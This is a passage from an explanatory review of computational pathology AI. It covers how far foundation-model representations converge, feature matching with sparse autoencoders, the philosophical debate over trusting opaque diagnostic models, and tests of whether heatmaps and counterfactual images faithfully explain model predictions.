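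Agreement would mean more if encoders from different developers, pretrained on different slides, represented tissue in the same way. Their embeddings can't be compared number by number, because they differ in length and the positions don't correspond. In *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Mishra and Lotter (2025) instead measured how far apart each of six foundation models placed the embeddings of every pair of tiles, using five batches of 10,000 tiles from four cancers. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' distances, which would be 1 if two models put all the pairs in the same order.

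The highest correlation was 0.555, between UNI2 and Prov-GigaPath. Of the pathology models, Virchow2 was the least similar to UNI2, even though the developers of both used the same training method.

All six models were more sensitive to the slide than to the disease. Tiles from different slides were farther apart than tiles from the same slide in 80% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. Tiles from different cancers were farther apart than tiles from the same cancer in only 56% to 61%, where 50% would mean no relationship. Part of the sensitivity to the slide is biological, as in Ebbert and Della Corte's prostate study. Some of it also comes from colour, because stain normalisation reduced Mishra and Lotter's measure of this sensitivity by 5.5% to 20.5%.

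*MOSAIC* (Chanda and Madiraju, 2026) compared 12 tile encoders and six whole-slide encoders using seven measures of similarity. Agreement was again moderate, and weaker at higher magnification. On one measure that runs from 0 to 1, the average similarity among five tile encoders fell from 0.61 at 5× to 0.55 at 20×. The encoders therefore represent tissue layout more similarly than cell detail. Encoders trained on the same kind of task were more alike on every measure in every comparison, while a shared architecture had a less consistent effect.

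Chanda and Madiraju also tried to translate between encoders, using matched tiles to learn a mapping from each encoder's embeddings to a common set of 64 numbers. Before the mapping, an embedding from one encoder was no help in finding the same tile among 5,000 embeddings from another. With the best mapping, the search succeeded 99.7% of the time. The encoders must therefore share a lot of information, but that information may include stain and scanner colour, which would help identify a tile as effectively as its cells would.

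Tests on diagnostic tasks are more informative about disease. The best single encoder, several encoders combined and the common 64 numbers all distinguished subtypes of lung or breast cancer with AUROCs of about 0.95 to 0.97. For mutations, the results depended on the representation. Using the common numbers raised AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.63 for one breast cancer gene but gave worse results than the alternatives for TP53 in lung and colon cancer. Chanda and Madiraju infer that subtyping relies on information that all the encoders share, while mutation prediction relies more on information specific to each. This fits Shahamatdar and colleagues' finding that networks located tumours reliably but relied on tumour subtype to predict mutations. Mutation predictors used in a hospital are therefore likely to disagree more than cancer detectors.

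### Matching individual features

Two encoders could also arrange tiles similarly but use different features. Researchers look for individual features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features from a large dictionary. But training the autoencoder also involves chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained several autoencoders on the same language model and text, changing only the seed. They used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another, maximizing the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a feature as shared if it and its match had a similarity of at least 0.7, both in what activates them and in what they add to the reconstruction.

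By that standard, two dictionaries for a small language model shared 42% of their features, and two larger dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for the small model, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of the unshared features were still easy to interpret, so they weren't just noise. Longer training and an older type of autoencoder both increased the overlap, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% overlap.

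One dictionary may therefore be an incomplete list of what a network uses. If a pathology network's dictionary has no feature for scanner colour, another seed might produce one. A pathologist who has named a feature for Gleason pattern 4 would also want to know whether it appears in a second dictionary.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) disputes the usual way of matching features, using separately trained language models rather than several autoencoders for one model. McCann found matches for 98% of features when comparing only what they add to the reconstruction, with a cut-off of 0.5. Yet an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than guessing their average. After McCann rotated the second model's activations to align with the first's, the autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variation. McCann concludes that the models learn the same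 features in different coordinates, and that researchers should report feature similarity along with how well the autoencoder reconstructs activations before and after rotation.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, McCann finds that the rotations look completely random. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave corresponding features pointing in almost unrelated directions, so we wouldn't expect 98% of them to match before the rotation is undone. They may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same random seed and kept part of that initial arrangement. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed produced the matches in another study. Second, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann's summary of the work, reports a control experiment in which random noise with the same averages and correlations as the real activations also scored 94% to 98%. A high score after rotation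 therefore can't establish that two models share individual features. Both studies used language models, and pathology encoders may differ.

### Whether convergence points to something real

If many networks with different designs and training data learn the same feature, the simplest explanation is that the feature reflects something in the world. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence for this view. The study covered 162 vision networks. It used 50 dimensions to describe how each network groups photographs of everyday objects, then scored how consistently each dimension recurs in the other networks. People could find no common theme in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared. Networks with more shared dimensions were also better at predicting both people's judgements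 of similarity and the activity of cells in the visual cortex of macaques. A common training set can't be the whole explanation, because macaques don't learn to see from internet photographs.

The convergence was far from complete. The most widely shared dimension scored 0.54 out of 1, and dimensions specific to one network contributed just as much as shared ones to how that network groups images.

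The argument is also weaker for pathology. BIFOLD's tests showed that encoders from many developers have converged on the hospital signature, which is real but isn't a sign of disease. Convergence is good evidence that a feature exists in the slides, but researchers still need the other tests, such as rescanning and stratified testing, to show that it belongs to the disease. Chanda and Madiraju found that similar training methods can also make encoders alike, whatever the slides contain.

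### Which differences make agreement informative

Agreement between two models is evidence against a particular error only if the models differ in whatever would cause it.

| What differs between the models | What disagreement can reveal | What the models can still share |
|---|---|---|
| Seed of the final layers | Close calls | Anything learned by the frozen encoder |
| Seed of the whole network | Cues that the data leave open | Shortcuts that improve the training score |
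| Encoder | Faults of one encoder | Shortcuts in the labelled slides |
| Hospitals that supplied the labelled slides | Shortcuts specific to those hospitals | Biological links found everywhere, such as that between BRAF mutations and MSI |
| Pathologists who set the labels | One person's grading habits | Mistakes that most pathologists make |

In the example of 1,000 slides, suppose a second developer trained models on slides from other hospitals, where the shortcut didn't predict the diagnosis. Its models split evenly on the same 100 slides but are right about the 40 that the first developer's models get wrong. Two models from the same developer would still disagree on 5% of slides, while one from each developer would disagree on 9%. A pathologist who reviewed those disagreements would find the 40 errors.

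A developer can also use the differences between retrained models to choose a better one. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, argue that having many equally accurate models is mostly an advantage. Their evidence comes mainly from tabular data, not images. In one loan example, two models had accuracies of 72% and 74%. Scrambling one variable increased the first model's loss, a measure of its errors, by 18% and the second's by 1%. If equally accurate pathology models differ this much in how much they depend on the scanner, a developer can rescan some slides and keep the model whose answers change least. The original test data can't identify that model, which is why *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) concludes that underspecified problems need information beyond the training set. The developer then has to test the chosen model on other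 slides.

A hospital can't retrain a commercial product, but it can ask the developer how much accuracy varied between seeds at each external site and how often two of the retrained models disagreed about a patient. It can also run two products on the same slides. Products from different companies may use the same public encoder or have been trained on slides from the same archive, so the hospital would need to ask both companies about their encoders and training slides before treating agreement as a second opinion.

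## Whether trust requires knowing how the model decides

In most of the tests so far, researchers change the slides, the patients or the training and see what happens to the diagnosis, but they don't follow the model's steps from image to answer. Philosophers call a model *opaque* if nobody can follow those steps. They disagree about whether a doctor may rely on an opaque model that has done well in every test. The answer determines whether a hospital should turn down a well-tested product because nobody can explain its diagnoses.

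### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

A much-discussed argument from 2019 is that evidence of accuracy should be enough to trust a network, just as evidence of benefit was enough for drugs whose mechanisms were unknown. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

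Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials proved them wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They developed more cancer than the comparison group, and more of them died.

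Some critics argue that choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate one harms patients. Suppose an opaque network misses 3% of cancers and an interpretable one misses 5%. A hospital that sees 1,000 cancers a year would miss 20 more with the interpretable model. Critics have called a general preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) dispute this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*.

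The comparison with drugs whose mechanisms are unknown justifies using a model only for the exact task on which researchers have validated it, and only after prospective trials against standard care. Few pathology networks meet that standard, since most of the evidence comes from archived slides.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also favour testing, but their reason is that current explanation methods are weak. Failures of these methods can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Until better methods exist, Ghassemi and colleagues consider rigorous internal and external validation a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They caution against requiring explainability for clinical use. Their case would weaken if someone developed a method that reliably exposed shortcuts.

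### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend *computational reliabilism*, the theory that a doctor is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. The doctor doesn't have to see inside the process but does need evidence that it is reliable. That evidence can come from checks against known answers and real data, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. In pathology, external validation would be an example of such checks, and rescanning would be an example of robustness analysis. Durán and Jongsma add that the same system can be more reliable at one hospital than at another.

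They also argue that explanations can't replace this evidence. The software that explains a network is usually a second program, and a doctor needs some reason to think that its heatmap or decision tree describes the network correctly. The second program may be just as opaque as the first, which would leave the doctor with the same problem.

Their position on transparency isn't entirely consistent. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. If it were necessary, closed-box testing alone could not establish reliability. The rest of their argument fits the first statement better.

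High accuracy alone doesn't satisfy the theory either. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a 2016 network by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that sorted about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals with an AUROC of 0.954. Durán argues that facial features don't justify believing that someone is a criminal, however high the score. Reliability also has to come from sound scientific practice and scrutiny by other experts.

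To show that their network wasn't merely overfitting, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and accuracy fell to 48%. But random labels also break the link between the label and any shortcut. A network that recognised where each photo came from would also have dropped to about 50%, so the check can't rule out shortcuts. They also considered lighting, angle and clothing, but this helps only with the cues they thought of.

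The philosopher Paul Humphreys raised a different objection, that one outrageous mistake can destroy our grounds for trusting a system even if it barely changes the error rate. In pathology, a network might confidently call an obvious cancer normal. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, takes the objection seriously and traces such errors to evidence of reliability that was inadequate, incorrect or missing. A hospital that followed this reasoning would suspend its trust in the network while it asked which check should have caught the mistake.

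### Models whose reasoning people can check

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that explanations of opaque models are unreliable, but concludes that developers should therefore build models that people can understand for high-stakes decisions. Durán and Jongsma's objection doesn't apply to such a model, because its explanation is the calculation itself.

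Rudin argues that a separate explanation can't match the original model everywhere, because if it did, the hospital could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the doctor can't tell which. Even an explanation that predicts all of the model's answers may give the wrong reasons. If dark stain and disordered glands always occur together in the test slides, an explanation based on glands will match the output of a network that uses only the stain.

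Rudin also rejects the assumption that interpretable models must be less accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences had similar error rates. Rudin expects accurate, interpretable models to exist for many problems, because many different models often fit the same data about equally well.

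Interpretable models are harder to build for slides than for criminal records because a single pixel means nothing by itself. For images, Rudin proposes prototype networks. During training, the network selects parts of the training images, such as the head of a blue jay, as typical of each class. It then compares parts of a new image with these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities to choose a class. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on.

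A prostate version could show the pathologist which stored glands led to a grade. But the pathologist still couldn't see why the network scored two glands as similar. It calculates similarity from embeddings, which usually carry the hospital signature, so the glands might match partly because their slides went through the same scanner. A prototype network would therefore need the same rescanning tests as any other.

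Another argument for knowing how the model decides is that pathologists may have information the model lacks. For example, radiotherapy can make benign prostate glands look malignant. A pathologist who knows that a patient has had radiotherapy must decide how far to discount the model's score, which is difficult without knowing what the score is based on.

Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require sellers to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A hospital can already ask for that figure, which would replace the invented gap between 3% and 5% with a real one.

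### Where reliability ends

No set of tests can cover every condition a model will be used in. If fixation, section thickness, stain, scanner and file compression each had five common variants, there would be 3,125 combinations, before counting differences between patients. Someone who knows how a model works may be able to predict where it will fail.

Durán's paper on rare errors gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch because its guidance software tried to store a velocity value above 32,767, the maximum for a 16-bit integer. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had always worked, but Ariane 5's different flight path produced a larger value. An engineer could have found the problem by checking the code against the new flight path, but more successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed it.

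A network's limits are not written in its code, but knowing part of how it decides can still help a hospital choose what to test first. A hospital that knows its prostate network relies on sharp gland borders can start with the thick sections among the 3,125 combinations, because thick sections can blur those borders. It would still have to test how much blur the network tolerates.

The same concern weakens the comparison with drugs. A trial of aspirin stays informative for decades because the molecule is always the same and human biology hardly changes. But a laboratory may replace its scanner, reagents and software within a few years, and the developer may update the network. Rudin warns that accuracy can drop substantially with new X-ray equipment.

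Defenders of testing can point out that some drugs face changing conditions too. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, so doctors monitor resistance and test samples. The comparison with drugs therefore supports relying on a fixed version of a network under the conditions in which it was tested, and testing again after every change. That is more work than most drugs require, and it doesn't protect patients from a change nobody notices.

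### What the pigeons learned

An experiment with pigeons is a useful check on intuitions about observers when we can't see how they decide. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) showed pigeons images of breast tissue on a touchscreen. The birds pecked one button for benign and another for malignant, and earned food for correct answers. Four birds improved from 50% correct, which is chance, to 85% in 15 days. They then got 85% of new images right, compared with 87% of familiar ones, so they hadn't just memorised the answers.

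Pooling the votes of four other birds gave an AUROC of 0.99, while the individual birds scored between 0.73 and 0.85. That result is weaker evidence of how the birds would do on new cases, because each bird had already trained on at least half of the images.

The pigeons failed at one radiology task, telling malignant from benign masses on mammograms. After 80 days, the two best birds got about 80% of the training images right. But the four birds had memorised those images, and on new ones they averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four days. The University of Oregon's *UO data ethicist cautions against overreliance on algorithms* wrongly states that pigeons can quickly learn to detect cancerous masses on X-rays.

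In *Should we replace radiologists with deep learning?*, the ethicist Ramón Alvarado (2022) responds to people who want networks to replace radiologists because networks are cheaper and more accurate. Alvarado argues that these advantages don't give us enough reason to trust a network in that role, because they wouldn't be enough for us to trust a pigeon that had them. Alvarado also doubts that anyone has yet established how reliable such networks are.

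Defenders of testing can agree that nobody should rely on these pigeons, since the birds had passed only the easiest test, on fairly straightforward images that a pathologist had chosen from one medical centre. The test on new mammograms also showed that the birds had memorised the training images, without anyone looking inside a bird's brain. To be consistent, these defenders should accept a pigeon that passed every test at many hospitals. Many people would still hesitate, but perhaps because a hospital can't copy a pigeon or keep it from ageing, which are not concerns with software.

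People who want to know the mechanism can point to another experiment by Levenson and colleagues, who noticed that the malignant tissue images tended to be darker and have more contrast. They trained four different birds on images with a single hue and matched brightness. These birds learned their training images equally well but got only about 70% of new ones right. The first group's 85% didn't show how much colour and brightness might matter. But the researchers learned this by changing the images, not by inspecting the birds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that we should ask what an observer relies on than that we have to look inside it.

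### Believing a result and acting on it

Durán and Jongsma conclude that reliability can justify believing a result but not, by itself, acting on it. They describe software that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both doctors trust the result and put safety first. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still see reasons to worry.

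Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that assessing reliability requires considering the users and the stakes for patients. People who act on a result also need their own reasons for thinking it reliable, so an institution usually has to divide up the work of checking. For example, a pathologist can't repeat an external validation, but the hospital can make someone responsible for telling pathologists which cases the validation covered.

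The need for an explanation may also depend on the software's role. Blackman, reviewing both sides of the debate in 2025, finds a compelling case against opaque systems that work autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. When software is only a second reader, a pathologist can check the spot it marks without an explanation.

### The facts that could settle the dispute

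Much of the disagreement depends on whether inspection finds failures that testing misses. In the best-known example, which comes from outside imaging, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the hospital records, but only because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. A test against those records would have counted the predictions as correct, but a hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home would have endangered these patients. The developers chose a less accurate model that let them see and correct the weight given to asthma.

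Defenders of testing reply that the records showed only who dies under the usual care and did not test the decision itself. Such a test could have revealed the problem, but it might have endangered patients, whereas reading the weight did not.

Rudin's example from imaging is less clear. Zech and colleagues noticed that their pneumonia network was picking up the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. Rudin believes that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, no one could have missed this. But tests at other hospitals had shown that the network's performance varied, so inspection may have explained a failure that testing could already detect. To compare the two methods fairly, researchers could plant known shortcuts in some networks, give one team only closed-box tests and another only explanations, and count the faults found and false alarms raised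 by each team.

How often such failures occur matters as much as who finds them. Suppose a scanner update raises the opaque network's miss rate from 3% to 15%, and the hospital takes two months to notice. At 1,000 cancers a year, the hospital would see about 167 in that time, and the network would miss 20 more of them than usual. If the interpretable model would have avoided the problem, one such update a year would cancel the opaque network's advantage, but the opaque network would still be safer if it happened only once a decade.

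The other open question is whether explanations are faithful, meaning they describe what the network actually does. In Rudin's example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend such methods in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and software more accurate together, which trials can check.

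Researchers can also test an explanation on the network itself by removing the feature it gives as the reason for a grade. If the explanation is correct, this should change the grade more often than removing other features at random. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (2026) reports that a prostate-grading network depends on its named features.

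## What heatmaps and counterfactual images can show

Heatmaps are the explanations pathologists see most often. They colour each part of an image according to how much it supposedly mattered to the prediction. A heatmap is faithful if the network's output depends on the parts it marks. Heatmap methods calculate the colours from different quantities, so the same shade of red can mean different things.

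### What the colours mean

*Gradient saliency* assigns a number to each pixel. If $S(x)$ is the network's cancer score for image $x$, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x},$$

or how fast the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This isn't the same as how much the pixel contributed. Suppose a score rises with the number of dark nuclei but levels off after 50. In a tile with 200 dark nuclei, lightening one of them changes nothing, so the gradient is zero even though those nuclei produced the score. *Integrated gradients* reduces this problem by averaging the gradients while the image fades in from a blank one.

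*Grad-CAM* uses the last layer of a convolutional network, a type that scans images with small filters. This layer contains a stack of coarse grids, each recording where one learned pattern occurs. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of grid $k$ at position $i,j$ and $y$ is the score, then

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big),$$

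where $Z$ is the number of positions. A bright area contains patterns that tend to raise the score. With two patterns weighted 2 and −1, an area where their strengths are 3 and 1 gets a value of 5. An area with strengths of 1 and 4 would get −2, which the formula replaces with 0, so evidence against the diagnosis doesn't appear on the map.

For slide-level models, developers usually display the attention weights $a_k$, which determine how much each tile counts in the slide's average embedding. If the final layer is linear, with weights $u$, each tile adds $a_k \times (u \cdot h_k)$ to the score. An invented slide with three tiles shows why attention alone is a poor guide:

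| Tile | Attention | Evidence for cancer ($u \cdot h_k$) | Added to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflamed tissue | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign glands | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| Tumour | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 |

The inflamed tile is the brightest on the map but adds nothing to the score of 1.4. Deleting it would raise the score to 2.8, because the other two weights would double. The map also gives benign glands and tumour the same kind of colour, although they change the score in opposite directions.

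Developers often rescale the attention weights so that the lowest on each slide becomes 0 and the highest 1, which means that even a slide without tumour has a bright region on its heatmap. *DTFD-MIL* (2022) found strong false-positive regions of this kind on tumour-free CAMELYON16 slides.

### The randomisation checks

A map can't explain what a network has learned if it would look the same for a network that had learned nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, and by retraining networks on shuffled labels. Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map after the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge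 detector, which outlines objects without any training. People can't detect this fault by looking at the map, because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later showed that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the check. A failure can therefore come from the choice of test images as well as from the method.

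Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on chest X-rays against four criteria, and every method failed at least one. For comparison, they made a single fixed map by averaging the outlines that experts had drawn on other patients' X-rays. This map contained no information about the patient or the network, yet it located pneumonia better than seven of the eight methods. The exception was XRAI, but its maps did not change enough when the researchers randomised the network's weights.

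The maps also differed between two networks of the same design trained from different starting weights. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity for collapsed lungs ranged from 0.18 to 0.64, depending on the method. Retrained networks can rely on different cues, so low similarity isn't necessarily a fault in the map.

### How the methods compare on tissue

Slide-level models allow a more direct test of faithfulness, because they accept any number of tiles. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, call it patch flipping:

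1. Rank a slide's tiles by their values on the heatmap.
2. Remove them 1% at a time, starting with the highest, and record the model's output after each step.
3. Repeat, starting with the lowest.
4. Measure the area between the two curves.

With a faithful map, the output falls quickly in step 2 and slowly in step 3, so the area is large. The test needs no labels, so a developer can run it on any slide.

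One comparison tested six heatmap methods and a random map across 60 combinations of dataset, encoder and aggregator. The simplest method had the best average rank, 1.8 out of 7. It runs the model on each tile alone and uses the output as that tile's value. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide the final score among the tiles, came next with 2.1 and was best for transformer models. Integrated gradients averaged 2.8. Attention and the two simpler gradient methods averaged between 4.4 and 5.9, and attention maps were often no more faithful than random ones. Attention did somewhat better on classification than on predicting survival or continuous measurements.

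Training can make attention more informative. *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning For Digital Pathology* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train models so that attention measurably contributes to the prediction. Removing the most-attended tiles lowers these models' confidence more than it lowers a standard model's.

A map can be faithful without matching what a pathologist would mark, or match without being faithful. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) reports measurements of both properties for three networks that detect breast cancer metastases in small tiles. Overlap in the table is the area that both the map and the pathologists marked, divided by the area that either marked. Faithfulness is the average fall in the predicted probability as software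 replaces the map's highest-ranked pixels with the tile's average colour.

| Method | Overlap (best network) | Faithfulness | Seconds per tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, which blacks out parts of the image and fits a simple model to the results | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP, which divides the score among pixels by a rule from game theory | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
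| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++ agreed best with pathologists, SHAP was the most faithful, and Grad-CAM was the fastest but worst on agreement and faithfulness. The gap in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP is uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The 95% confidence intervals are far apart (0.515 to 0.525 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.453 to 0.467 for SHAP), but a test on the same tiles gives a p-value of 0.12. The faithfulness scores also have a weakness, because a tile with flat patches of colour no longer looks like tissue, and the probability may fall partly for that reason.

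Costa da Silva also found that more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, and took this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of disease. But with only three networks, the rankings by accuracy and by closeness to the outlines would match by chance one time in six. The study measured overlap only on tumour tiles that the network had classified correctly, so it can't show whether a map would help a pathologist notice a mistake.

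*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital* (2026) found that the maps changed between hospitals but did not identify errors. For one common design, there is a mathematical reason for this. These networks compute a score by averaging each of their final grids $A^k$ and adding the averages with fixed weights $w_k$. A class activation map shows the value of $\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$ at each position, so its average is the score itself, apart from a constant. The map shows how the score is spread over the image, so it isn't independent evidence that the score is right.

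### Where the model looks and what it responds to

Suppose one network recognises a laboratory's tumours by their irregular glands and another by their deeper purple stain. Both networks' heatmaps mark the tumour, and both pass patch flipping, because removing the tumour tiles removes both cues. The heatmaps therefore can't show which network will fail when the laboratory changes its stain.

A network can be trained to produce heatmaps that concentrate more on the lesion, but its classifier may still use evidence from elsewhere, as *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) points out.

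To separate the two cues, a tester has to change the colour and keep the shapes. *From What to How* (2025) did this with a skin lesion classifier. Altering the red in the photographs lowered accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%, so the classifier had been relying on redness. Testers can do the same in pathology with Schoenpflug and colleagues' method of recolouring slides.

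Heatmaps also don't show how a model combines the features it detects. A model might predict a good outcome only when tumour and immune cells occur together, but a heatmap would just mark both. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely a slide-level model follows a readable rule like this.

### Testing an explanation in words

In *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025), Schirris, Marcus and colleagues from the Netherlands Cancer Institute and the University of Amsterdam argue that a heatmap is only a measurement. They define an explanation as a description in words that predicts the model's output, so experiments can prove it wrong.

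Schirris and colleagues tested a published model that estimates risk from bowel-cancer slides. Its developers' analyses suggested that aggressive tumour and tumour growing into fat raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it. Schirris and colleagues built a slide viewer that recalculates the score as the user moves a tile-sized window across the tissue. The score consistently rose as fat cells mixed with tumour came into view, which is consistent with the developers' explanation. But it also rose when healthy glands came into view, which contradicts it. Immune cells raised the score in some places and accompanied low scores in others. The experiment isn't perfectly controlled, because as new tissue enters the window, other tissue leaves it on the opposite side.

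They then scored whole explanations automatically. OpenAI's GPT-4o described each of 132 tiles in words. Given only that description and an explanation, it had to predict whether the model's score was high or low. The table gives the AUROC of these predictions:

| Explanation | All 132 tiles | 29 tiles with the most extreme scores |
|---|---|---|
| Camels raise the score, cows lower it | 0.55 | 0.60 |
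| Immune cells raise it, tumour lowers it | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Tumour raises it, immune cells lower it | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| The detailed explanation | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The nonsense explanation did little better than chance and the reversed one did worse than chance, so the method can detect bad explanations. But it could not show that the detailed explanation was better than a one-line version, so this test does not support the claims about fat and tissue organisation. The researchers also used only a few tiles, which they picked by hand from 15 slides.

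Even a high score wouldn't rule out a correlated cause, such as stain colour.

### Changing the slide

A *counterfactual* is an altered version of a slide that shows what would change the model's prediction. The simplest kind changes only which tiles the model receives. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 method by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues that removes, adds or duplicates tile embeddings. If adding tiles of immune cells lowers a risk score, the model responds to something in those tiles. All the tissue is real, but tiles from another slide carry that slide's stain, so a tester should use tiles from the same slide where possible.

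SCALE generates new tissue instead. It uses a sparse autoencoder to find the pattern that most distinguishes the target diagnosis from the current one, giving more weight to tiles with high attention. It then shifts the embeddings of the highest-attention tiles towards that pattern. An image generator turns the new embeddings into tissue images, and the original model processes the edited slide.

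Qin and colleagues tried nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides. Editing about 6% of the tiles on normal colon slides brought the predicted probability of tumour close to 1. Editing half the tiles on slides positive for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes some throat cancers, brought the probability of "negative" close to 1, but editing every tile on HPV-negative slides raised the probability of "positive" only to about 0.7.

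These results show that the models respond to the edits, but not which part of an edit they respond to. SCALE defines each pattern by averaging the embeddings' features over ten example tiles, and that average could include traces of the laboratories that made the tiles. Qin and colleagues report that colour normalisation made no meaningful difference, but Ebbert and Della Corte could still identify slides after converting them to greyscale. A useful control would be to shift tiles towards an unrelated pattern whose examples come from the same laboratories. If the prediction changes just as much, the tissue structure isn't the reason for the change.

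Qin and colleagues say two outcomes should prompt an investigation. If the prediction changes without any coherent change in diagnostic features, the model may be using stain or background texture. If the prediction stays the same after a clear and appropriate change in the tissue, the model may not be using features that pathologists consider decisive.

### Whether the altered image is still realistic tissue

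Neither outcome means much if the generated image shows something that couldn't exist. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns of unrealistic textures and of edits that violate biological constraints, such as the shape of nuclei.

Six pathologists reviewed 30 of SCALE's edits, with two assessing each edit, without knowing which method produced which image. In 55 of 60 assessments, they rated SCALE's image more plausible than those from two simpler methods. In 58 of 60, they judged it closer to the target diagnosis than the original image. But they weren't asked to compare the edits with real tissue of the target type, so SCALE's images could have rated well on both questions even if they looked artificial. A stricter test would mix edited and real images and ask pathologists to pick out the edited ones. If they are right about half the time, they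 can't tell the difference.

Networks can respond to image changes that people don't see, and saliency maps may not reveal them. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in a way that lowered a commercial prototype's AUROC by 8.6% without affecting its saliency map. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time.

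A tester therefore also needs measurements:

- **Regenerate tiles without the requested change.** The prediction should stay the same. If it moves, the generator itself is affecting the model.
- **Measure what changed.** An edit meant to enlarge nuclei should enlarge them and leave the stain alone. *CPathOGen* (2026) checks both realism and the requested change before showing its images to a model.
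- **Look for seams.** SCALE added an average jump of 3.7 brightness levels (out of 255) where edited areas met, compared with 18.9 when the generator made each area separately.

### Using a heatmap as evidence

A heatmap can disprove a claim about where a model finds its evidence, provided the map has passed a test such as patch flipping on that model. If a developer says a model relies only on tumour but a faithful map gives high values to ink or healthy tissue, the tester can delete those tiles and rerun the model to see whether the diagnosis changes, which would disprove the claim.

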